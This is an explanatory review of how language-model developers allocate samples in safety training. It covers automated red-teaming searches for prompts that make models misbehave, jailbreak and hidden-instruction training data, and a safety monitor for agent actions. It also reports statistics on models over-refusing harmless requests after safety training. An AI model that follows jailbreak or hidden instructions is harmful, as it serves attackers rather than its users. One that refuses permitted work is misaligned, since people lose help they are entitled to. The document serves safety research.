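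Searching for rare failures takes many samples. If 10,000 prompts each fail once in 1,000 attempts on average, drawing 128 samples per prompt would take 1.28 million samples and find a failure on about 1,200 of the prompts. Pilots of eight samples per prompt do little to narrow the search, because even prompts that fail far more often can give eight safe responses in a row.

GRPO also makes poor use of the failures it samples. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the update from a group with a single failure has a multiplier of 0.33 when the group has eight responses but only 0.09 when it has 128. Averaged over all groups, including those with no failure, the multiplier becomes only about four times as large when each group has 16 times as many responses. A developer could avoid this dilution by training on the failure paired with one safe response.

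The judge's accuracy also matters more here. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, about half of the responses it flags for this prompt will be safe. GRPO would then make those safe responses less likely. A person may need to check the flagged responses, but there should be few of them.

### Training on a small selection of safety data

A developer may not need to sample every safety prompt heavily if a small set of well-chosen examples is enough. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal activations how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer. From about 40,000 training examples, they selected the 700 with the largest drop.

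Before training, 19% to 38% of attacks on two DeepSeek models succeeded, depending on the model and the test. Training on the 700 examples reduced this to between 3% and 6%, and training on all 40,000 reduced it to between 1% and 2.5%. The small set left two to six times as many successful attacks as the full set, though Yin and colleagues call the results comparable. Their main comparison doesn't include 700 random examples, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the selection.

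This method could also miss whole kinds of harm. If a model doesn't recognize a type of request as harmful, the estimate is low from the start and has no room to drop. The method would then rank those prompts near the bottom, even though the model handles them badly.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, studied a different problem, which is that fine-tuning a model for a task such as mathematics or translation can weaken its earlier safety training. Mixing in some safety examples can help. In a preliminary test, they gave every harmful prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its answer. For all three models, training on prompts the model had answered unsafely prevented more attacks than training on prompts it already refused.

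DataRx uses this finding to rank prompts. It compares the model's response to each harmful prompt with a reference refusal and selects the prompts with the largest gap, again measured in the model's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues describe this as sampling for what is missing, by which they mean a tendency to refuse rather than a category of harm.

The experiments used one safety example for every 100 task examples, and the results are averages over seven tasks. For Llama3-8B, 20.2% of attacks succeeded with no safety data, 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails and 13.7% with examples chosen by DataRx. The random examples probably raised the rate because the dataset contains many poor responses. DataRx chooses only from refusals, so part of its advantage comes from leaving those responses out. With Aegis, a cleaner dataset, 7.5% of attacks succeeded with random examples and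 4.3% with examples chosen by DataRx.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested something close to a minimum number of examples for each category of harm. They added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones, choosing the safety examples either at random or equally from every category. With 150 safety examples, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.48 for random selection and 1.32 for equal shares, compared with 2.37 for no safety data. Limiting the equal shares to refusals of harmful requests lowered the score to 1.19. With 1,000 safety examples, random selection scored 0.57 and equal shares 0.53, so balancing the categories made less difference when there was more safety data.

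In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DataRx usually beat Pham and colleagues' category-balanced selection of refusals. With BeaverTails data and Llama3-8B, 13.7% of attacks succeeded with DataRx and 27.9% with the balanced selection. With Aegis data, the figures were 4.3% and 6.0%. These figures are averages over all harmful prompts, so they don't show how either method did on small categories.

Kumar and colleagues used less data by training on preference pairs in order of difficulty. They sorted the pairs by whether the untrained model's own response was closer to the safe or the unsafe response in the pair, then trained in three stages from easy to hard. Two models trained this way on a random 75% of the pairs from each stage gave fewer harmful responses on all three test sets than the same models trained with standard DPO on all the data.

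The missing quarter still affected the results for one of the models. The table gives the share of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from a single run of each method.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all data | 18.7% | 38.5% |
| Curriculum, 50% of data | 6.0% | 53.3% |
| Curriculum, 75% of data | 4.4% | 13.5% |
| Curriculum, all data | 5.4% | 0.4% |

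Of these four studies, only the one by Kumar and colleagues breaks down its main results by category of harm, and only for models trained on all the data. Categories that each supplied less than 5% of the training prompts made up 39% of the test prompts. In these rare categories, the rate of harmful responses was 29.7% with standard DPO and 7.5% with the curriculum. In the common categories, the rates were 16.5% and 4.4%.

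The rare categories therefore did worse under both methods, although rarity alone didn't determine the results. The rarest category, with 0.9% of training prompts, had no harmful responses under either method, while requests for unqualified professional advice, with 1.3% of prompts, still had a harmful response rate of 18.7% with the curriculum. Without the same breakdown for the smaller datasets, we can't tell whether the saving led to more harmful responses in a rare category. Zhang and colleagues found that adding more safety data sometimes increased successful attacks, and they suggest that the selected examples may have covered too narrow a range of harms.

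### Over-refusal

Training heavily on harmful prompts can make a model refuse harmless ones. GRPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average rate of harmful responses from 52% to 13% but raised its refusal rate on XSTest from 0.4% to 25.6%. The average safety error only partly reflects this increase, because over-refusal is one of its four parts. A model that refused everything would have a safety error of 25%, lower than that of either DeepSeek model before training.

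Pham and colleagues found that as they added more safety examples, over-refusal rose and the reduction in harm became smaller. Zhang and colleagues also found that improvements in safety generally came with more over-refusal. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found over-refusal of at most 1.6% after training, but they started from models whose refusal behavior had been removed.

Including harmless prompts in training helps reduce unnecessary refusals. A model trained with only Beacon's filtering and reference answers refused 14.4% of XSTest questions. Adding Beacon's two rules for harmless prompts reduced this to 1.2%. One rule penalizes changes from the original model's behavior on harmless prompts. The other lowers the reward for a safe but useless response. If a refusal of a harmless request scores 1 for safety, 1 for honesty and 0 for usefulness, its reward is 0.67, compared with 1 for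 an answer that scores 1 on all three.

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their defender on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the final stage. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it refused more XSTest questions than before, mostly ones that involved fiction or role-play. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10. The attacking model had often disguised harmful requests as fiction, so the defender probably learned to associate fiction itself with harm.

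None of these studies varied the number of samples per harmful prompt, but reallocating samples could cause the same problem. Suppose a developer draws eight samples for each of 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, and keeps every acceptable response. With success rates of 95% and 30%, the data would contain 7,600 helpful answers and 2,400 safe responses to harmful prompts, most of them refusals. If a rule moved half of the harmless prompts' samples to the harmful ones, the numbers would be 3,800 and 3,600. The developer can prevent this shift by giving the two kinds of prompt separate budgets, or by keeping a fixed number of responses per prompt regardless of how many the model generates.

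The definition of success also has to differ between the two kinds of prompt. For a harmless prompt, a refusal should count as a failure. A rule that used only a safety score would count the first refusal as a success and stop sampling before the model had produced a useful answer.

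## Adaptive search for prompts that expose failures

The methods so far divide samples among prompts the developer already has. A developer can also spend part of the budget on finding new prompts that make the model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming, and then add them to the training data with safe responses. In automated red-teaming, one language model writes test prompts, the model under test responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is harmful.

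When a test exposes a failure, the developer can test more prompts of the same kind, which will probably expose more failures, or try kinds that haven't produced any yet. Suppose the model fails on one kind of prompt half the time and on each of nine other kinds 1% of the time. With 1,000 tests, three simple rules for choosing prompts give the following results on average.

| Rule | Failures found | Kinds of failure found |
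|---|---|---|
| Test each kind 100 times | 59 | 6.7 of 10 |
| Test each kind 20 times, then spend the other 800 tests on the kind that failed most | 412 | 2.6 of 10 |
| Drop each kind after its first failure | 9 | 9.2 of 10 |

The second rule finds seven times as many failures as equal testing but misses most kinds of failure. The third finds nearly every kind but only one example of each, which may be too few to train on. Collecting 20 failures of every kind would take about 18,000 tests.

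### Confident errors

One way to find failures is to look where a model is unsure of its answer, but this misses cases where the model is confident and wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies these errors, called "unknown unknowns." In its example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs from photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may rely on it and confidently label a white dog as a cat.

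Their method first sorts the classifier's confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence. A bandit algorithm then treats each group as an option. It checks one random input from every group against the true label, then chooses groups with a variant of UCB1, the rule that adds a bonus for options with few trials. Because it never checks the same input twice, a group can run out of errors, so the algorithm gives older results less weight as the group shrinks.

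Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three sets of text and one of cat and dog photos, letting it check 20% of the confident predictions. It had lower regret than choosing inputs at random or choosing the least confident ones. On the photos, it often checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and rarely checked white cats, which were in it.

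This works only if errors cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters. If errors were spread evenly across the groups, the bandit would do no better than choosing groups at random.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the bandit earns the same reward for a near-copy of a known error as for a new kind of error. It therefore keeps searching near its first finds. In their own test with cat and dog photos, its first five finds were mostly similar-looking tabby cats. They proposed measuring a set of discovered errors by

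the sum over all inputs x of c(x) × s(x)

Here c(x) is the classifier's confidence on input x, and s(x) is the similarity between x and the most similar error found so far. Suppose two groups each contain 100 inputs, all with confidence 1. The similarity is 0.8 between inputs in the same group and zero between groups. The first error found in a group adds about 80 to the total, and the second adds only 0.2. If only the first group has produced an error so far, another check there has an expected gain of 0.18 even if 90% of its inputs are errors, while a check in the second group has an expected gain of 0.8 even if only 1% are.

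An algorithm that greedily maximizes this measure scored 24% to 46% higher on it than the bandit across four datasets. That comparison favors the greedy algorithm, since the bandit was designed to maximize the number of errors. The measure also gives more weight to common kinds of input. In the set of 10,000 prompts with three in Welsh, an error on a Welsh prompt could add at most 3 to the total if that prompt resembled only the other two. A search using this measure could therefore still neglect rare prompts.

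### Composing test prompts

Language models can write new test prompts, so a search isn't limited to a fixed set of inputs. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) starts from a public library of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for presenting them. An existing method combines these requests and tactics at random into instructions for the model that writes the test prompts. Zymet and colleagues instead choose the combinations with Neural Thompson sampling.

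In each trial, a small neural network evaluates 500 random combinations. For each one, it predicts how likely the resulting prompt is to expose a failure and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution centered on the prediction, with a spread set by the uncertainty, and uses the combination with the highest score. As in other forms of Thompson sampling, this leads it to try some unfamiliar combinations. The algorithm trains the network on each result and never reuses a combination that has exposed a failure.

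One setting controls how much the algorithm explores. Zymet and colleagues compared an exploring version and an exploiting version against random composition, using 10,000 trials on each of three open models. The table gives the number of successful tests, followed by the number of different harmful requests among them.

| Model under test | Random | Exploring | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 / 2,408 | 3,626 / 3,021 | 5,673 / 2,613 |
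| Llama-3-70B | 876 / 864 | 1,552 / 1,321 | 4,500 / 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 / 1,763 | 2,465 / 2,240 | 5,579 / 1,900 |

Both adaptive versions found more distinct requests than random composition on every model. Random composition produced little repetition, but more than 90% of its tests on Llama-3-70B were unsuccessful. On that model, the exploiting version had five times as many successes as random composition but found only 22% more distinct requests. The exploring version had about a third as many successes as the exploiting version but found more distinct requests.

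The exploiting version's requests were also more alike. Their average similarity, where 1 means identical, was about 0.24 on all three models, compared with about 0.15 for the exploring version and 0.15 to 0.17 for random composition. On Mistral-7B, the exploiting version's average similarity rose from 0.15 in the first 500 successes to 0.24 in the sixth 500 and later passed 0.3, while the exploring version's stayed near 0.15.

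Zymet and colleagues also grouped the successful requests against Llama-3-70B by topic. The exploiting version still covered a similar range of broad harm categories, but more of its successes were in medical and health topics. A developer who counted only the categories covered would miss this concentration.

Using more tactics per combination also helped. On Llama-3.3-70B, going from one tactic to three reduced the exploiting version's successes from 5,579 to 3,711 but raised the number of different requests from 1,900 to 2,725.

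These experiments didn't include retraining the models on what the search found, so they don't show what a model would learn from it. The algorithm also learns from the judge's verdicts, so it could concentrate on topics where the judge wrongly reports harm. Every version used the same library, so the experiments couldn't show whether the search would find a harm that the library lacks.

### How soon a sampler reaches every prompt

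Adaptive evaluation also requires deciding when to sample a prompt again and when to try another. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts in a benchmark a model handles reliably. For JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, this is the number of prompts that the model refuses more than 95% of the time. The paper's greedy sampler always chooses the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty in that number.

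The table gives the share of prompts sampled at least once. MT-Bench tests conversation, while GAIA and ALFWorld test models on multi-step tasks.

| Responses generated per prompt, on average | GAIA | ALFWorld | MT-Bench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 66% | 100% | 26% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing responses equally would reach every prompt with one response each. The sampler is slower on JailbreakBench because of the 95% threshold. One refusal is weak evidence that a model refuses more than 95% of the time, so the sampler tests the same prompt again. By Kher and colleagues' formula, it tries a new prompt only after four refusals in a row, which fits the steady rise of about 25 percentage points in the table.

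A single harmful response, by contrast, leaves only about a 0.5% chance that the refusal rate is above 95%, so the sampler sets the prompt aside. This is efficient for evaluation because the answer for that prompt is almost settled. It would be a poor rule for generating training data, because the developer needs to work on prompts that produce harmful responses.

The coverage figures also depend on having a fixed list of prompts. Once the sampler has enough data on some prompts, the unsampled ones offer the largest gain, so it eventually covers the whole list. A search for new prompts has no fixed list to cover. The figures also count a prompt as covered after a single response, which may not yield a usable training example. Finally, training changes the model, unlike evaluation, so earlier results can become out of date.

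The delay still matters for data generation. With an average budget of two responses per prompt, a similar rule would leave about half of the harmful requests with no data, even though it has no step that drops unsampled prompts.

### A cell for each category

A search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one effective family of test prompts, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. One remedy is to divide the possible tests into a grid and reserve a cell for each kind. A common algorithm for this is MAP-Elites, which works in four steps:

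1. It takes a test from one of the filled cells and changes it slightly.
2. It runs the new test and scores how serious the failure is.
3. It works out which cell the new test belongs to.
4. It keeps the new test if that cell is empty or holds a less serious failure.

Each category has its own reserved cell, so a severe failure in one category can't displace a mild one in another. But a reserved cell doesn't ensure that the search tests that category at all, whereas a guaranteed share of samples does.

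In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), MAP-Elites reached 63% of the cells on Llama-3-8B, compared with 61% for PAIR, which repeatedly refines its test prompts, and 5% for random search. On another model, PAIR reached more cells than MAP-Elites (395 to 227) but found clear failures in fewer of them (73 to 146). The number of cells a method reaches is therefore a poor guide to how many kinds of failure it finds.

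The advantage over random search may disappear on a small grid. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched a grid of 25 cells for errors in a model that scores mathematical reasoning step by step. With equal budgets, random search found errors in 48% of the cells, as did testing every cell in turn. MAP-Elites found them in 40%, and a search for the single worst error found them in 12%. A developer with only 25 categories may find it simplest to test each one.

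Shihab and Afrin also proved that covering a large share of cells doesn't guarantee any limit on the severity of the worst uncovered cell. If a developer completely fixes 96% of the cells, the average severity across all cells is at most 4% of the maximum, but one remaining cell can still be as bad as the worst was at the start. In a simulation with 576 cells, the worst remaining failure was 95% as severe as the original worst at 55% coverage, no less severe at 82%, and still 62% as severe at 96%.

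### Filling gaps in a taxonomy

A developer can also direct the search at categories with few examples. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) did this for a safety monitor, a model that checks each action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. The monitor learns from trajectories, step-by-step records of an agent's work. *StepSafe* classifies each violation in four ways: which safety rule the agent broke (12 categories), what mistake it made (10), what harm resulted (10) and where the pressure to act unsafely came from (8).

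A language model wrote 512 unsafe trajectories to add to the monitor's training data. Of these, 328 targeted the monitor's errors and 184 targeted categories with too few examples. Each is paired with a safe one that is identical up to the violation, so the monitor can't learn to treat the whole situation as dangerous.

The additions increased the share of unsafe trajectories with failures in incident response, such as unsafe recovery after something goes wrong, by a factor of 3.2. The share with reporting mistakes grew by a factor of 7.9, and the share where the pressure came from an agent's stored memory grew by a factor of 2.7. Environmental harm remained essentially uncovered, as did violations caused by a faulty or contradictory policy given to the agent.

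Gu and colleagues don't explain why these gaps remained. Part of the reason may be that the new tasks came from 12 domains, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and none was specifically about the environment. Identifying a gap isn't enough if the source of new prompts rarely produces situations that would fill it.

Growth rates can also make coverage look better than it is. A category whose share grows 3.2 times from 0.5% is still only 1.6% of the data. Coverage of combinations is sparser still. Choosing one category from each of the four lists gives 9,600 combinations, though many would make no sense, and 512 trajectories can cover at most about 5% of the 9,600. Gu and colleagues found that the additions improved the monitor overall, but didn't break the improvement down by category.

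### Searching again after training

Returning to known failures is less of a problem if the developer retrains the model between searches, because fixing one kind of failure pushes the next search toward others. Zymet and colleagues suggest that quickly homing in on a model's weaknesses can be useful in this setup.

This depends on how complete the fix is. In the example with ten kinds of request, suppose training lowers the worst failure rate from 50% to 0.5%. The other nine kinds, at 1%, now fail more often, and the search can move on to them. If the rate falls only to 5%, the first kind still fails five times as often as the others, and a rule that counts failures will keep returning to it.

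A developer can avoid this by making repeated failures of the same kind count for less, as Bansal and Weld do, and by capping the number of tests for each kind. Neither step helps with kinds of request missing from the taxonomy, so part of the budget has to go to prompts from outside it, such as a random sample of real users' requests.

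## What developers report about their own training

Companies and research institutes that release a model's weights often publish a technical report on how they trained it. These reports give a better picture of everyday practice than the experiments described so far. This section covers only reports of this kind, and developers that keep their weights private may work differently.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

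Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 in several rounds. In each round of rejection sampling, the 70-billion-parameter model generated K answers to every prompt, and Meta kept the highest-scoring one. *Llama 2* (2023) doesn't state the value of K, although one chart plots the best and median rewards for up to 100 samples.

Meta gave every prompt K samples, but its model still lost a skill. At first, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version before it, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported a considerable improvement, but published no figures.

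Meta also scored safety prompts differently in the later reinforcement learning stage. A separate safety reward model supplied the reward for any prompt Meta had tagged as likely to produce an unsafe response. For other prompts, the safety model's score counted only if it was below 0.15. This threshold caught 55% of unsafe responses on Meta's safety test set, so an unsafe response to an untagged prompt could still be rewarded for being helpful.

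*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically drew 10 to 30 samples per prompt. Earlier versions of the model graded coding answers for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with full marks on both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter had unintentionally removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. Meta fixed this by revising the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, not by drawing more samples.

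### The same number of samples for every prompt

The newer reports mostly describe reinforcement learning, where 16 samples per prompt is a common choice. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, as did NVIDIA in the main reinforcement learning stage for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says "a high number of rollouts per query" was helpful. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI drew eight samples per prompt to test difficulty before training.

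The table compares the reports that cover general training as well as reasoning. "Not stated" means the description of the relevant training stage gives no figure.

| Report | Samples per prompt | Selection by success rate | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Not stated | Not stated | Separate reward model for tagged prompts |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10 to 30 | Not stated | Proportions set by hand |
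| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 16 | Drops prompts with a 100% pass rate | Included in reward model training |
| *Olmo 3* | 8 in the difficulty test | Drops prompts with a pass rate above 62.5% | 5.9% of preference prompts; not a reinforcement learning domain |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 16 | Drops prompts the model consistently gets right | Two of 21 reinforcement learning environments; share not stated |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 16 | Tests difficulty first; threshold not stated | A reinforcement learning domain, plus a specialized teacher model; share not stated |
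| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 16 | Tests difficulty first; threshold not stated | Included in fine-tuning data; no named share in distillation |

These entries describe what developers did, but not whether it helped. A new model usually comes with new data, new rewards and a new algorithm, so nobody can credit a better score to the filter or the group size alone. As one exception, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares random sampling with a schedule that moves from easy prompts to hard ones, keeping the proportions of each domain the same. The model learned steadily across several domains with the schedule, while random sampling favored easier tasks and kept it from learning the harder ones well.

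In the reinforcement learning runs for which developers state the number of samples per prompt, every prompt in a given stage gets the same number. Results from earlier samples affect whether a prompt is used, and sometimes when, but not how many samples it gets. Methods in the research literature allocate samples much more flexibly.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes an approach closer to adaptive allocation. It uses a small looped model, which can run its input through the same layers several times. Each prompt gets 16 samples, but prompts with low pass rates are more likely to get extra loops, so hard prompts tend to get more computation per sample.

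Developers would benefit from sampling that takes less compute. For Olmo 3, generating responses took about 5 times as much compute as training on them for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. Developers may still sample the same number of responses for every prompt because it is convenient, and because the evidence for adaptive methods comes mostly from far smaller models.

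NVIDIA saved samples another way in the final stage of training Nemotron 3 Ultra, by having the model answer each prompt only once. A specialized teacher model evaluates every token of the answer. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the model did, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. This method, called on-policy distillation, doesn't need a mixed group because the signal comes from the teacher instead of from comparing responses. NVIDIA found no additional benefit from sampling several answers per prompt, so each batch could include 1,024 different prompts.

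### Dropping prompts by success rate

Filtering prompts is a crude way to allocate compute, because each prompt gets either the full number of samples or none. Developers' thresholds differ a lot, especially for hard prompts. For the olympiad proofs in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), NVIDIA kept only problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes removing prompts that are too easy or too hard before training, then filtering again during training, which brought substantial further benefits. The Qwen team wanted prompts that were as challenging as possible but still learnable, and ended up with only 3,995 of them for its reasoning stage.

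*AgentOmnia* (2026) drew training tasks evenly from difficulty levels between 0% and 80%, including tasks with no successes. Each task came with a reference solution.

The next table gives the chance that a prompt survives three of these filters. The Nemotron column assumes eight test attempts per prompt.

| Success rate | Nemotron 3 Nano: drop if all pass | Olmo 3: drop if more than 5 of 8 pass | Olympiad recipe: keep if 1 to 3 of 4 pass |
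|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 86% | 88% |
| 90% | 57% | 4% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

The olympiad filter has an 81% chance of discarding a problem with a 5% success rate. If the problem stayed in, a group of 16 samples would have a 56% chance of including both successes and failures.

A model may not learn from a hard prompt even if the prompt stays in the pool. The Olmo developers' main filter kept prompts with no successes, but they halved the data for eight types of mathematics task that were especially difficult for the model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they also used active sampling, a version of DAPO's dynamic sampling, which leaves out any group in which every response fails.

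### How safety prompts get their share

All three filters would almost always drop a safety prompt that the model handles correctly 99.9% of the time. Whether this happens in practice depends on where safety prompts enter the pipeline. Two of the 21 reinforcement learning environments in *Nemotron 3 Super* concern safety. One trains the model to avoid unnecessary refusals, and the other trains it to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). NVIDIA describes the filter as applying to the whole mixture and mentions no exception for safety prompts.

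The jailbreak prompts would probably pass this filter anyway, because NVIDIA repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to attack an early version of the model and collected the ones that often succeeded. The filter would be more likely to remove plain harmful requests that the model reliably refuses, leaving no samples to correct the model if it later refused them less reliably.

The Olmo developers trained on safety prompts before reinforcement learning. Their preference data for the reasoning model includes 200,000 prompts, of which 11,881 are safety prompts. For every prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The weaker model probably fails more often, so this method avoids a long search for rare failures. But the developers didn't check which response was safer, so some pairs may contain two safe responses or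 two unsafe ones.

For Llama 3, Meta manually set the proportions of harmful requests, borderline requests that only sound harmful, and ordinary helpful examples. It found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one, and that safety training in English didn't readily carry over to other languages. It therefore added data language by language while tracking harmful responses and unnecessary refusals.

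*Llama 2* describes an experiment in which Meta trained six models on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. According to Meta's own reward models, the average safety score improved and the very low scores gradually disappeared as the amount of safety data grew, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. With more safety data, the models also refused harmless borderline prompts more often.

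If each domain has a fixed share of samples, an allocation rule can't move samples from safety to mathematics because mathematics offers larger gains. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, every batch contains a fixed proportion of prompts from each domain. NVIDIA also found that training on a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks. This is a good reason to keep every important category in training, though NVIDIA didn't report the effect of leaving out safety alone.

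As developers add more domains, each gets a smaller share of the training batch. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, each domain contributed so few samples to a batch that its training signal was diluted. NVIDIA responded by training more than ten specialized teachers, including one that resists instructions hidden in documents and other data that an AI agent reads.

For its successor, NVIDIA first divided distillation prompts among agentic tasks (35%), reasoning (25%), alignment with human preferences (20%) and visual tool use (15%). The other 5% went to a frozen copy of the model itself, which serves as the teacher for any domain without a specialized one. Training on the frozen copy discourages changes in the model's behavior but can't teach it anything new. NVIDIA then changed the shares for a second stage because some skills had improved faster than others, which is adaptive allocation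 done by hand and across domains instead of prompts. No share is specifically for safety, though the alignment share may include some safety prompts.

### Neglect within a fixed share

A category's share of the samples can differ from its share of the training signal. Suppose a batch has 256 prompts with 16 samples each, and 13 of the prompts (5%) are for safety. If the model responds safely to each of them 99.9% of the time, the safety prompts produce only about one mixed group, meaning one whose samples get different rewards, every five steps. If 60% of the other groups are mixed, safety supplies about one in 700 of the groups that GRPO learns from.

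Active sampling could make this worse. If the developer replaces each unmixed group with a prompt from the whole mixture, most of the places reserved for safety would go to other domains. To keep safety's share at 5%, the developer would have to replace each unmixed safety group with another safety prompt, which would take a longer search.

The signal can also be very uneven among the safety prompts. If one of the 13 is a jailbreak that works half the time, it supplies about 84% of the mixed groups from safety prompts. The other 12 could have almost no effect on training, even if they cover self-harm, fraud and medical advice.

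Keeping only successful attacks also skews the training data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's safety teacher, NVIDIA had one model rewrite hidden instructions until a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, followed them, and kept only the successful attempts. The data covers four types of attack, but it favors attacks that work on Nano, and the larger model may have different weaknesses.

Broad categories make such gaps harder to notice. *Dory1.0-4B* groups safety with instruction following and other domains. Together they make up about 17.4% of the reinforcement learning data, but that figure doesn't show how much of the data concerns safety. Rare languages can be excluded before samples are even allocated. When the Olmo developers chose real user conversations for reinforcement learning, they took only English ones from their main source, which would exclude any request in Welsh.

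Developers have corrected uneven categories in their training data. The Olmo developers found one fictional character in 1,284 of about 58,000 chat examples and limited each character to 10 examples. For financial tasks, NVIDIA compared its data with a list of question categories and generated new questions to fill the gaps. A similar audit of safety data would need to count mixed groups as well as prompts.
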